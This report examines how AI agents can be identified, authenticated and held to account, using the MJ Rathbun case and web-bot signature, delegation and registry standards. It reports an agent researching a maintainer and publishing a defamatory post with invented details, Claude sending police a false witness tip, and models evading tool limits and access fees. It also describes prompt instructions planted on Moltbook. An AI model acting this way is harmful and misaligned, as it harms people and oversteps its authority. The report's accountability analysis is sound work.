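Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun, run by an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small change to speed up the library's code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the task came from a list labelled as good for first-time contributors. Matplotlib requires a human who understands the change to take responsibility for any new code, so Shambaugh rejected the change.

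The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. The post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented some made-up details as fact. The agent later published an apology and kept offering code to other projects.

The agent used accounts set up for it on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers share code. Nobody had stolen a password or taken over anyone's profile, so login security had nothing to detect. Two-factor authentication would only have stopped someone else from logging in as Rathbun.

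The agent took its name and profile picture from Mary Jane Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog discovered this by running an image search on the picture. The choice was probably a joke, since the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program whose users are fond of crabs and lobsters. The identity still counts as invented here because the agent presented itself as a scientific programmer, and readers were unlikely to think that Rathbun was submitting Python code.

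### What readers could learn about the principal

Readers could soon tell that Rathbun was software. Willison pointed to a suspicious row of crustacean emoji on the account's profile. Shambaugh later plotted the account's GitHub activity, using a method that a reader had sent him. The account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. A person would have slept during that time, so the pattern is good evidence that a program was running the account, although it can't show whether somebody sent the program an instruction during those hours.

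Finding the principal was much harder. The agent's website didn't help. Rathbun's *About MJ Rathbun* lists programming languages and numerical methods, and gives the author as MJ Rathbun. The agent's hours of activity didn't reveal a time zone either, because it was often replying to other people and so followed the habits of US users. In a comment about who was responsible, the agent named its own account, "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", as the party that had deployed it.

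Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if they preferred, and to prove their role by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of Rathbun's accounts. This test would have exposed a stranger who falsely claimed to be the operator. But as another login check, it would have confirmed only that the person writing controlled Rathbun's account, and Shambaugh still wouldn't have known who they were.

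Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh notes that this person could publish on Rathbun's blog, so they probably were the operator. They called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

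Almost everything the public knows about the operator comes from the operator. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. GitHub and the model companies may know more, since Anthropic traced some fraudulent Claude accounts through payment methods and internet addresses. But an operator who runs an openly available model on their own computer leaves no such records with a model company.

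### The false police tip

An agent can also mislead people without using a name. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

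Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

In this case Claude invented a witness without opening an account or supplying an invented name. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, the police objected that the model had passed off made-up information as coming from "a person with knowledge of a homicide". A tip form that accepts blank names helps witnesses who are afraid to give theirs, but it also has no identity check to pass. Because Claude obeyed the rule against personal data, its message looked like one from a frightened witness.

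Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Rathbun's readers had a name but no principal. In this case, the principal was a well-known company prepared to answer for its agent, but it didn't know about the tip for ten weeks.

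Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour it found into four categories:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

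None of these categories is about registering under a false name. The closest case may be a set of visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that 20 were filed through a US State Department website during tests of Anthropic's models, one in May and 19 in August. It is unclear whose names were on the forms, so they are weak evidence that Claude invents identities.

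### Copying an agent

Shambaugh says the agent that attacked him is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". An OpenClaw agent is largely a folder of files, plus access to a model and the keys to its accounts. If the operator copied all this to 100 computers, 100 agents could log in as MJ Rathbun. There is no sign that anyone duplicated the agent.

If 100 copies of an AI agent logged in with the right keys, every login would be correct and none would count as a false accept. A person sharing a password with 99 friends would first have to persuade them to take part, and one of them might tell someone else.

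Each copy would also keep its own notes, so if one promised a maintainer to fix a bug, the others would have no record of the promise. The maintainer would see a single contributor who seemed to have forgotten it.

The operator could instead give every copy a different name. A project might then receive a patch from one agent and approving reviews from 99 others, all with the same instructions and owner. This is a Sybil attack. Ford's remedy of gathering people in a hall to count them doesn't work on software, which has no body. Any limit would have to apply to the people who run the copies.

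### Changing an agent under the same name

OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file, which its operator published, describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructs it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contains none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to make a model misbehave.

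The file also includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" or a line about championing free speech had appeared, so the agent may have added them. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human author, while others read like a model's work. Shambaugh asked for the file's history, which would help show who wrote which lines, but the public has only the finished version. Meanwhile, the operator was changing the underlying model.

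A login is supposed to show that the same contributor has returned, but for an agent it shows only that the same key is in use. A maintainer who has accepted 20 good patches from MJ Rathbun has learned something about a particular model with particular instructions. Both may be different by the 21st patch, even if it arrives a few days later, whereas a person rarely changes that much in so short a time.

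Someone without the key may also be able to change the agent. Rathbun's operator says the agent spent some time on Moltbook early on, and Shambaugh thinks it may have absorbed something there. Wiz warns that while Moltbook's database was open, anybody could have planted instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. If an agent copies such an instruction into its personality file, it will act on it under the same name and account, and a stronger password would not prevent this. There is no evidence that this happened to Rathbun.

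An agent can also change for the better, and its name then carries blame that no longer fits. After the attack, the operator told Rathbun to "act more professional". If that worked, maintainers who refused to deal with Rathbun afterwards were judging an agent that had since changed, and they had no way to check.

### Acting beyond the principal's intentions

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said their messages were usually five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its work, they typically answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

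Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates from someone with a stake in the matter, but he argues both sides carefully. The speed of the research and the style of the writing suggest that a machine wrote it. But the operator is anonymous, nobody outside has seen the agent's logs beyond GitHub, and the operator could have sent instructions at any time during those 59 hours. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack.

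Identifying the person behind a human pseudonym usually settles whose intentions lay behind the words, but identifying Rathbun's operator would not. Anthropic is similarly unsure of the intentions behind the police tip. Bot Mutiny quotes the company's view that Claude was apparently "only producing example content for the task" and not trying to mislead anyone, though Anthropic says further analysis may change this view.

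Under any of Shambaugh's three explanations, the person to approach is whoever controlled the account, whether or not they intended the attack. They either wrote it, approved it, or started an agent and told it to act without asking. Their share of the blame depends a lot on which of these they did, but a court or an employer could weigh that only after finding out who they are.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. The operator presumably still has the files, and could start the same agent under another name in an afternoon. Maintainers who had dealt with MJ Rathbun would see an account with no history.

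## Signed requests and delegated authority for AI agents

MJ Rathbun had accounts, but many agents visit websites without one. They request a page and may give a name in a text field called User-Agent, where anyone can write anything. Sites therefore tend to recognise automated visitors by their internet addresses, but an agent on rented computers may share its address with unrelated users and have a different one next week.

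The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group that wants agents to sign their requests. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, lists protection against impersonation as one reason for this. The group's main draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), describes how the signing would work. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which sells protection against unwanted bots, and Major works at Google, which runs some of the best-known bots on the web.

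### How a signature works

The signer's software generates two linked numbers, a private key k that it keeps secret and a public key K that it publishes. To sign a message m, it calculates

σ = Sign(k, m)

and sends σ, the signature, along with the message. Anyone can then calculate Verify(K, m, σ), which gives "yes" if σ came from exactly this message and the private key that belongs to K. If somebody changes one character of the message, the answer is "no". Working out k from K would take far too long to be practical.

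Unlike a password, a signature doesn't require the site to hold any information about the secret in advance, so an agent can use one key at thousands of sites it has never visited.

Under Web Bot Auth, an AI agent's operator creates a key pair, publishes the public key and signs the agent's requests with the private key. Nobody else has to vouch for the operator. Passport chips also use digital signatures, but a state signs the holder's details.

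### One signed request

Suppose a company called Cartwheel runs a shopping agent, and a customer asks it to find walking boots. The agent visits the website of Larkfield, a shoe shop.

1. Cartwheel has already published its public key in a file, called a key directory, at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. The agent writes a request for Larkfield's boots page and signs it. The signature covers Larkfield's domain, the address of Cartwheel's directory, an identifier for the key, and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
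3. The agent sends the request, the signature and the directory's address to Larkfield.
4. Larkfield's server fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the file came from Cartwheel's domain. The server keeps a copy for later requests.
5. The server finds the key with the right identifier and checks the signature and the times.
6. The server applies Larkfield's own policy, which might be to show the page, limit the agent's speed or refuse the request.

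Meunier and Major distinguish three results of the check. A request is *verified* if everything matches and *invalid* if the signature fails or has expired. It is *unverified* if the server can't complete the check, perhaps because Cartwheel's directory is offline. They advise sites not to treat an unverified request as verified or invalid. An unsigned request provides no information about the sender, who may well be a person using an ordinary browser.

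The signature may also cover less than a shop expects, because the minimum version covers Larkfield's domain but not the page or the contents of a form. Someone who obtains such a request, for example from a badly run intermediary server, can reuse its signature for a different request to Larkfield until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page's address and a digest of the contents, which a shop should probably require for purchases.

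### What a valid signature proves

A verified request shows that its signer had the private key for a public key that Cartwheel publishes. In the notation for logins, the claimed identity c is the directory's address, and the template is the public key stored there. Whoever controls the address chose the key, so the registrant, e(c), and the rightful owner, o(c), are almost always the same party. The check is therefore very good at stopping impersonation, but there is no mismatch to detect when the operator invents an agent and registers an address for it.

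A valid signature also shows control of a domain if the key is at the fixed location, because internet standards reserve that location for the domain's operator. Meunier and Major also allow operators to publish keys elsewhere on a site, but the proof is then weaker. For example, a student who is allowed to put files on a university's web server could publish a key there, and a valid signature would not mean that the university runs the student's agent.

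The main benefit is that Larkfield can tell that today's visitor has the same directory address as last week's, even if Cartwheel has changed its internet addresses and replaced its keys. As with Rathbun's login, this doesn't show that the same model is running with the same instructions. It also doesn't rule out that someone has stolen Cartwheel's private key. After a theft, Cartwheel can remove the matching public key from its directory, but it has to wait for every site to refresh its copy.

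Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether it is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. To protect privacy, they prohibited keys tied to a specific person in the August version of the draft, but they only advise against them in the September version. Under either version, a signature normally leads to a company or product name, and anyone who wants to identify the principal has to look further.

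The signature also doesn't show how many other identities the signer has. The protocol ignores anything after a question mark in a directory's address, so an operator can't create new identities by changing that part. But the owner of a domain can usually create any number of subdomains, each with its own directory, at almost no cost. If Larkfield lets each signer view 100 pages an hour, an operator with 1,000 subdomains can view 100,000.

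Larkfield could count all the subdomains of one domain together, but that would sometimes punish honest operators, because some hosting companies give each customer a subdomain. An attacker could also buy 1,000 separate domains, for about $10,000 a year if each costs $10. In Douceur's terms, requiring separate domains is a resource test, and for many purposes a cheap one to pass. Meunier and Major don't try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another, since their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised".

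### An impostor and a newcomer

Suppose an attacker wants to buy up Larkfield's limited-edition boots and resell them. The shop gives Cartwheel's agent quick access to its stock, so the attacker first pretends to be Cartwheel.

The attacker can send the address of Cartwheel's directory but doesn't have Cartwheel's private key. If the attacker names its own key in the request, Larkfield won't find that key in the directory, and the request is unverified. If the attacker names Cartwheel's key, the signature won't match, and the request is invalid.

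The attacker then registers a domain under the made-up name Thriftwell, publishes a new key there and signs the request with it. Larkfield's check succeeds at every step and correctly establishes that the request came from Thriftwell, even though no one had heard of Thriftwell before that day.

| Sender | Result of the check | If Larkfield admits only agents on its list | If Larkfield admits every verified agent |
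|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwheel | Verified | Admitted | Admitted |
| Attacker posing as Cartwheel | Invalid or unverified | Refused | Refused |
| Attacker as Thriftwell | Verified | Refused | Admitted |
| Honest developer with a new agent | Verified | Refused | Admitted |

The signature stops the impostor under both policies. But the last two rows are identical, because the check doesn't help Larkfield tell Thriftwell from an honest newcomer. Larkfield could sensibly admit both with tight limits and watch what they do, though the attacker can respond by inventing more names.

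An attacker can still impersonate someone else if a server stores every key it has seen and looks keys up by their identifiers alone. Suppose Larkfield's server does this. The attacker first visits as Thriftwell, so that the server stores Thriftwell's key, and then sends a request that names Cartwheel's directory but uses Thriftwell's key. The server finds the stored key, verifies the signature and records the visitor as Cartwheel. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the directory's address and the key together. They point out that the real Cartwheel couldn't detect this attack, because the server never fetches Cartwheel's directory. This would be a rare case of impersonation in which the victim has no more chance of noticing than if the identity had been invented.

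The attacker could also register a name that looks like Cartwheel's, with the letter l replaced by the digit 1. Software that compares the two addresses won't confuse them, but an employee adding agents to Larkfield's list might.

### Allow-lists and new developers

An allow-list would keep Thriftwell out, and many sites have good reason to want one. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites figures of about 35% for bot traffic at Wikimedia and over 50% for automated traffic in Cloudflare's data. A small shop can't investigate every operator behind that much traffic.

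This makes things hard for the honest developer in the last row. If her agent compares prices at 5,000 shops that all use allow-lists, she needs 5,000 approvals before it is useful, and she has no record of good behaviour because no shop has admitted her agent. Shops would probably leave the decision to a few large companies that manage bots for them. She would then need only a handful of approvals, but a refusal from one company could shut her out of thousands of shops.

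In *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, Nottingham (2026) reports similar worries within the IETF. If most sites expected signatures, it would be harder to launch new bots, and some markets might become more centralised. Some participants also object that sites could use signatures to block accessibility tools or agents that people have chosen to use. Others think sites need more control because there is so much bot traffic.

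The existing system also disadvantages small developers. Nottingham explains that a bot's reputation mostly attaches to its internet address, so a developer who changes hosting company loses that reputation, and one who shares an address may be penalised for another user's behaviour. Signatures would remove this disadvantage, but it is hard to say whether they would help or harm small developers overall. That depends on how many sites refuse unknown signers, and nobody has much experience of this yet.

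Rescorla and Barnes propose a compromise. A bot's operator registers with an organisation called an anchor, which might check that the operator is a registered company or charge a fee. The bot then proves to each site that it has an endorsement from the anchor without revealing which customer operates it. As with personhood credentials, a nullifier stops the bot from reusing one endorsement to get extra credentials from the same site within a set period. A site that accepts the anchor's endorsements has to accept new developers along with famous companies, since it can't tell them apart.

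For the same reason, the site can't block one misbehaving customer of an anchor or keep a record of what each bot did. Rescorla and Barnes concede that a bot can get several credentials if registration is cheap and the standards are low. Thriftwell's owner would need to satisfy an anchor, which is more than the signature draft requires. How much more depends entirely on the anchor. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their design has not had significant security analysis.

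### When recognition is enough

Signatures are useful even if they don't catch Thriftwell, because many sites just want to recognise agents they already know. A company that hires a monitoring service to test its website every minute needs to let the service through its defences, and it already knows who the service is from their contract. The main danger here is an impostor, and a signature protects against that much better than a name in a text field.

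Meunier and Major list eight uses for signed requests, such as limiting traffic and auditing bots' behaviour, and judge that the directory's address is enough for six of them. The other two need a domain because the site looks up information attached to a name. Nottingham is less confident and writes that allow-lists and block-lists imply some link to a real-world identity.

They may both be right about allow-lists. If Larkfield finds out who runs Cartwheel before adding it to the list, the address is enough from then on. But a blocked operator can return under a new address, so a block-list of addresses mainly works against operators who value the reputation they have built up, such as a search engine.

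Limits on permissions also work whoever is behind the agent. If Larkfield's website lets unknown agents read product pages but not reserve stock, Thriftwell can't buy up the boots without logging in as a customer. The shop then relies on its customer accounts, as it does when a customer sends an agent to buy something.

### Authority from a user

Suppose a customer named Maria wants Cartwheel's agent to buy her a pair of boots through her account at Larkfield. The easiest way is to give the agent her password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on identity for agents, calls this a serious mistake that is already common. The agent is in effect impersonating Maria with her consent. Larkfield can't tell the two apart, its records attribute the agent's actions to her, and the agent can do anything she can.

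OAuth, a widely used standard for granting software limited access to an account, avoids this. A purchase might work as follows:

1. The agent sends Maria to Larkfield's own login page with a description of what it wants to do.
2. Maria logs in there, so Cartwheel never sees her password.
3. Larkfield shows her the request, and she approves it.
4. Larkfield gives the agent a token that stands for limited permission: Cartwheel's agent may buy one pair of boots through Maria's account, for at most $150, before Friday.
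5. The agent presents the token with its order. Larkfield refuses if the boots cost $180 or if the agent tries to buy a second pair.

Larkfield's records can now show that Cartwheel placed the order on Maria's behalf. She can cancel the agent's access without changing her password, and if the agent goes wrong, it can waste at most $150.

In practice, many tokens are cruder than this and grant broad permission to "place orders", although NIST describes an extension to OAuth that allows more precise limits. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can also use it, and NIST says developers leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Another OAuth extension makes the agent prove it has a particular private key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

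The token shows that somebody logged in to Maria's account and approved the purchase, but not that Maria exists. If Larkfield opens accounts for anyone with an email address, the inventor of Tobias Wrenfield can register him as a customer and authorise an agent to act for him. Larkfield will then see Wrenfield's name and the agent's, which will both match its records even though neither identifies a real person.

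This hardly matters to a shop that has been paid. A lender would need to have checked the person when it opened the account, because delegation relies on the identity proofing the service did then and can't add to it.

In January 2025 South and other researchers proposed a more general scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people log in to one site with an account from another. A service would receive one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third that records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. The service could then check the agent's authority and later trace an action to an account.

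The first token comes from a provider such as the user's employer or email company, and the scheme depends on what that provider knows about the user. An employer has usually met its staff, or believes it has. A free email service may know only that somebody chose a name and a password. All three tokens could be valid in either case, so a service that needs a real person has to find out how the provider checked its users.

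### Payment mandates

Payments need stronger evidence of what the customer approved, because a customer may later deny having agreed to a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the customer's approval in signed statements called mandates. If the customer is present, she approves the final basket and its price. If she wants the agent to buy something while she is away, she signs a mandate in advance that states what it may buy and on what conditions.

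Maria's mandate might allow one pair of walking boots for up to $150. If the agent finds a pair for $130, Larkfield and the companies that process the payment can check that the order is within the limits. If the agent buys a $130 tent instead, the mandate is evidence that she didn't authorise it. Her complaint would be weaker if the agent bought boots within the limits and she disliked them.

A mandate is useful against a thief who has Maria's card number but not her signing key, though it relies on the card belonging to a real customer. Sam, the invented borrower, has a genuine credit card because a lender believed his credit file. The fraudster can set up a signing key for Sam and correctly approve every purchase until he stops paying. The mandates would prove that Sam's purchases were authorised, but the lender's mistake was issuing the card, which a registry check such as eCBSV might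 have prevented.

A signed approval is also weak evidence of a decision if the signer paid little attention. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which an agent asks so often that people click "allow" without reading. Suppose Maria's agent asks for permission 40 times a day and she approves each request within a second. The records would show 40 decisions by an identified person, but she could reasonably say that she had made hardly any of them. With a broad mandate, she makes one careful decision, but the agent then makes many others without her.

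### Agents that instruct other agents

Cartwheel's agent could ask a second agent to find the best price, and that agent could ask a third to place the order with Larkfield. Larkfield then wants to know whether the third agent's authority goes back to Maria.

One approach is for each agent to pass on a token that names everyone before it in the chain. The authority should stay the same or shrink at each step. If A₀ is everything Maria permits and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the permissions of the three agents, then

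A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

where ⊇ means that the set on the left contains everything in the set on the right. Maria allows $150, so Cartwheel's agent might pass on authority to spend $140. If the third agent arrives with permission to spend $170, somebody in the chain has exceeded their authority, and Larkfield should refuse the order. NIST mentions work on "transaction tokens" that would carry this information along the chain.

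Web Bot Auth doesn't provide proof of delegated authority. A request can carry several signatures, and Meunier and Major give the example of an agent that works through a browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser company adds a second signature that covers the first. This shows that the browser forwarded a request containing the agent's signature, but Meunier and Major explain that it doesn't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. They leave delegation to other documents.

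Even a complete chain would be only as reliable as its first link. If the user at the start is Wrenfield, each later agent can prove that it has his permission, but even a chain of ten agents may not include one identified person. The agents in the middle may be invented too. A fraudster who runs both the second and third agents can make them look like independent businesses that have checked each other. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of the number of parties, much as with vouching in Douceur's argument.

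A longer chain also makes it harder to decide who is responsible. Suppose the third agent misreads "size 12" and orders 12 pairs of boots. Maria approved one pair, Cartwheel passed her instructions on correctly, and the third agent's operator is a company that none of them chose directly. A good record of the chain would show where one pair became 12. But to get its money back, Larkfield would also need the operator's legal name and address, which a signature may not provide.

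### The state of the standards

None of this is settled. The IETF's working group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 and its operational guidance in August. Instead, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (IETF, 2026), the signature draft's history, shows that the group adopted the draft as a working-group document on 1 September. The draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. The group's July meeting agenda (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and the anonymous alternative, so the choice between identifying bots and keeping them anonymous was still open to discussion.

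The group's charter excludes several of the hardest problems: identifying an agent's user, giving bots reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part. These exclusions make the group more likely to finish its work, but they also mean that a site can't rely on the finished standard to determine whether Thriftwell is honest. Another IETF group considered a related draft in February 2026. Pauly (2026), who announced the call to adopt it, describes a choice of methods for distributing keys, including pseudonymous keys and delegation by token.

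The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit that maintains OpenID Connect, has concentrated on delegation. Its 2025 announcement, *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges*, introduced *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a long paper by South (the lead author), Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The paper lists chains of delegation and agents that serve several users among the problems for the future. In March 2026, the foundation made a submission to NIST on security for AI agents. These documents are guidance, not standards. Biometric Update reports that the community group behind them doesn't draft formal protocols, and that it was still poorly defined how an agent should identify itself to outside servers and what a token passed between agents should contain.

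NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. Their questions include how to link an agent's identity to a person's and how to prove later that a person authorised an action. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In mid-November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments", though NIST had published a summary of the responses. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's new term for AI.)

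Booth and colleagues intend to start with agents inside companies and government agencies. This is reasonable because an employer can register each agent, record which staff member is responsible for it and restrict what it can access. The employer already knows the person who registers each agent, so an invented agent should stand out because it isn't in the register.

Agents that members of the public send to other people's websites are harder to identify. NIST acknowledges in a blog post that a business has little or no control over such an agent's identity and may struggle to distinguish it from a human, especially if the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. Booth and colleagues' initial project excludes "external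 agents from untrusted sources", which describes both Thriftwell and the honest developer with a new agent. They say later stages could include agents that deal with the public.

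## Registries that tie an AI agent to hardware, a person or a deposit

Larkfield, the shoe shop in the earlier example, can block Thriftwell, but the attacker can buy another domain name for about $10 and come back. Several proposals would make the next name more expensive, or tie it to a person or company that a victim could hold responsible.

### One identity per chip

In *Agent Identity Registry System*, Drake (2026) proposes a worldwide register in which an agent's identity can depend on a physical security device, such as a USB security key or a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most recent PCs. In the April version, Drake gave "Sybil attacks at scale" as a reason for the register and argued that requiring N devices for N identities would make large-scale identity fraud "economically infeasible".

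The register is one person's proposal, published as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. No IETF working group has adopted it. The latest version, 05, is dated 27 October 2026 and expires on 30 April 2027. Drake runs 1id.com, which registers agents this way, and the two services listed as accepting the identities.

An agent on a computer with a TPM would register as follows:

1. The agent sends a registrar the manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the chip.
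2. The registrar checks the certificate against a shared list of accepted manufacturers.
3. The registrar sends a challenge that only this chip can answer. In answering it, the chip creates a signing key that never leaves the chip.
4. The registrar calculates a fingerprint of the built-in key and sends it to the organisation that operates the register. The operator refuses the application if the chip has ever backed another identity.
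5. The operator issues a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants. The registrar then gives the agent short-lived tokens to show to websites.

Agents without such a device can still register, but they get a lower "trust tier", which appears in their tokens. The tiers differ in what a second identity costs:

| Where the agent keeps its key | What another identity requires |
|---|---|
| The computer's TPM | Another TPM |
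| A USB security key | Another security key |
| A secure enclave, such as Apple's | Often just another key on the same device |
| A rented virtual machine | Whatever the cloud company charges for another key |
| Ordinary software | Another key, which is free |

MJ Rathbun ran on a virtual machine and would probably have had one of the lower tiers. So would many honest agents, because small developers often rent their servers. A company that runs 1,000 agents on one large server would need about 1,000 security keys to give each agent a hardware-backed identity.

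In the May version, Drake allowed separate registers, and one device could get a different identity in each. The October version has a single register, which removes this loophole but gives one operator a lot of power. Drake acknowledges the risk and would let a governing body replace the operator, though that body doesn't exist yet.

The chip also makes an agent's identity harder to copy. If Rathbun's operator had copied a registered agent to 100 computers, only the one with the right chip could have signed as Rathbun, unless the others sent it their messages to sign. But like a Web Bot Auth signature, the chip's signature would not show which model or instructions the agent was using.

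It wouldn't identify the operator either. Drake writes that the system accommodates human operators but does not require them. The May version had an optional field for an operator's email address. The October version keeps contact details out of the central record, though a registrar may collect them separately.

### Dishonest registrars and permanent identities

Websites trust that the registrar examined a real device. A dishonest registrar could make up 10,000 fingerprints, and the operator would accept them because none is a duplicate. Drake concedes that the central index "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar". Corrupt issuers of personhood credentials pose the same problem. In both cases, the remedies are similar and include audits and withdrawing the authority to register or issue.

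Only the agent can retire its identity; the register's operator can't remove it. Drake compares the register to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". Websites can refuse to deal with an agent, and separate services can track its reputation. The chip stays reserved even after the agent retires its identity, so a badly behaved agent can't reuse the chip to get a hardware-backed identity with a clean record.

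This permanence causes problems when someone sells the device. If the seller has retired the identity, the buyer can never use the chip to register another. If the seller hasn't, the buyer can sign as the seller's agent because, as Drake notes, whoever holds the hardware controls the identity. A fraudster could therefore buy a security key with a three-year record of good behaviour.

A fraudster with money can also buy new devices. If an accepted security key costs $30, then 1,000 identities cost $30,000. That might deter someone who wants to win votes on Moltbook, but it would have made little difference to the credit card ring of 2013, which stole nearly $29,000 per invented borrower. By October, Drake had moderated the argument, which now relies on identities being "costly to obtain and accountable once used" rather than on a fixed ratio of identities to devices.

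The system is also unfinished. 1id.com still uses an older method for step 3, and Drake has tried the new one on only four TPMs.

### AgentKit and the person behind an agent

World, which scans people's irises to stop them from enrolling twice, links agents to people instead of chips. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes AgentKit as a set of tools that lets someone delegate their World ID to an agent.

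The agent needs a cryptocurrency wallet, essentially a key that can sign messages and make payments. The agent's owner registers the wallet once in AgentBook, a record on World's blockchain. Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, says an Orb must have scanned the owner first. According to Worldcoin's instructions, registration ties the wallet to an anonymous identifier for the owner.

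When the agent visits a participating website, it signs a short-lived message that includes the site's address. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search service then looks up the wallet in AgentBook, gets the owner's anonymous identifier and checks whether that person has any free uses left. If not, the agent has to pay.

Quartz reports that a person can register "one or many" agents with AgentKit, which lets websites limit what those agents get in total. At Exa, two agents with the same owner share one free trial. If a trial consisted of 100 searches, someone with 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, would get 100 free searches instead of 8,800.

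This works only if the website counts owners rather than agents. A forum that only checks that each agent has a verified person behind it would let one person's 1,000 agents all vote.

AgentKit also does little to identify the owner after an agent causes harm. Browserbase says an agent can prove that it is "human-backed without revealing who that human is". The iris check doesn't require a name, so World may have no name to give a court. GitHub could have used AgentKit to ban every agent belonging to Rathbun's operator, but Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer Rathbun attacked, still wouldn't have known whom to sue.

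In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an AgentKit engineer argues that it is extremely hard to reason about accountability without proof that a human is involved. That is reasonable if accountability means that bans should remain effective, but a victim who wants an apology or compensation needs more than this proof.

The owner's anonymity also has limits. A personhood credential produces a different number for each service, but every website that uses AgentKit looks up the owner in the same registry, so websites could probably compare identifiers and work out which agents have the same owner. Browserbase says one wallet can handle both identification and payments. An investigator might trace those payments to a cryptocurrency exchange that knows the owner's name, but a victim can't count on that.

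A fraudster can pay people to register agents for him. This may be cheaper than buying their credentials, because Worldcoin requires registration only once per wallet. A student could approve a stranger's wallet in a few minutes and keep her own World ID. She would be sharing her free trials and risking a ban, but that may not matter much to her if she has no agents of her own.

People who can't reach an Orb can't take part. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that proof of being human still required an Orb in October 2026. Unchained describes wider access to AgentKit, but that also requires a verified World ID. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World is now offering its tools to banks. A bank already has to establish a customer's name, so it would mainly gain a check for duplicates.

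### Free registration and public reviews

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone register an agent and relies on reviews to expose the bad ones. Its first draft came out in August 2025. Singh (2026) lists its authors' employers as MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* gives the addresses of working identity and reputation registers on Base, a blockchain network that Coinbase started.

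To register an agent, the owner sends a transaction to the identity registry and receives a token with the next available number. The token points to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses. Nobody checks whether the description is true, and the only cost is the transaction fee. The owner can later change the file or transfer the token.

Clients can give the agent a score from 0 to 100. In one revision of the standard, the agent has to authorise each client to leave a review. According to Ethereum's text, this only partly prevents spam, because "Sybil attacks are still possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents". An agent's owner can authorise reviews from other accounts they own.

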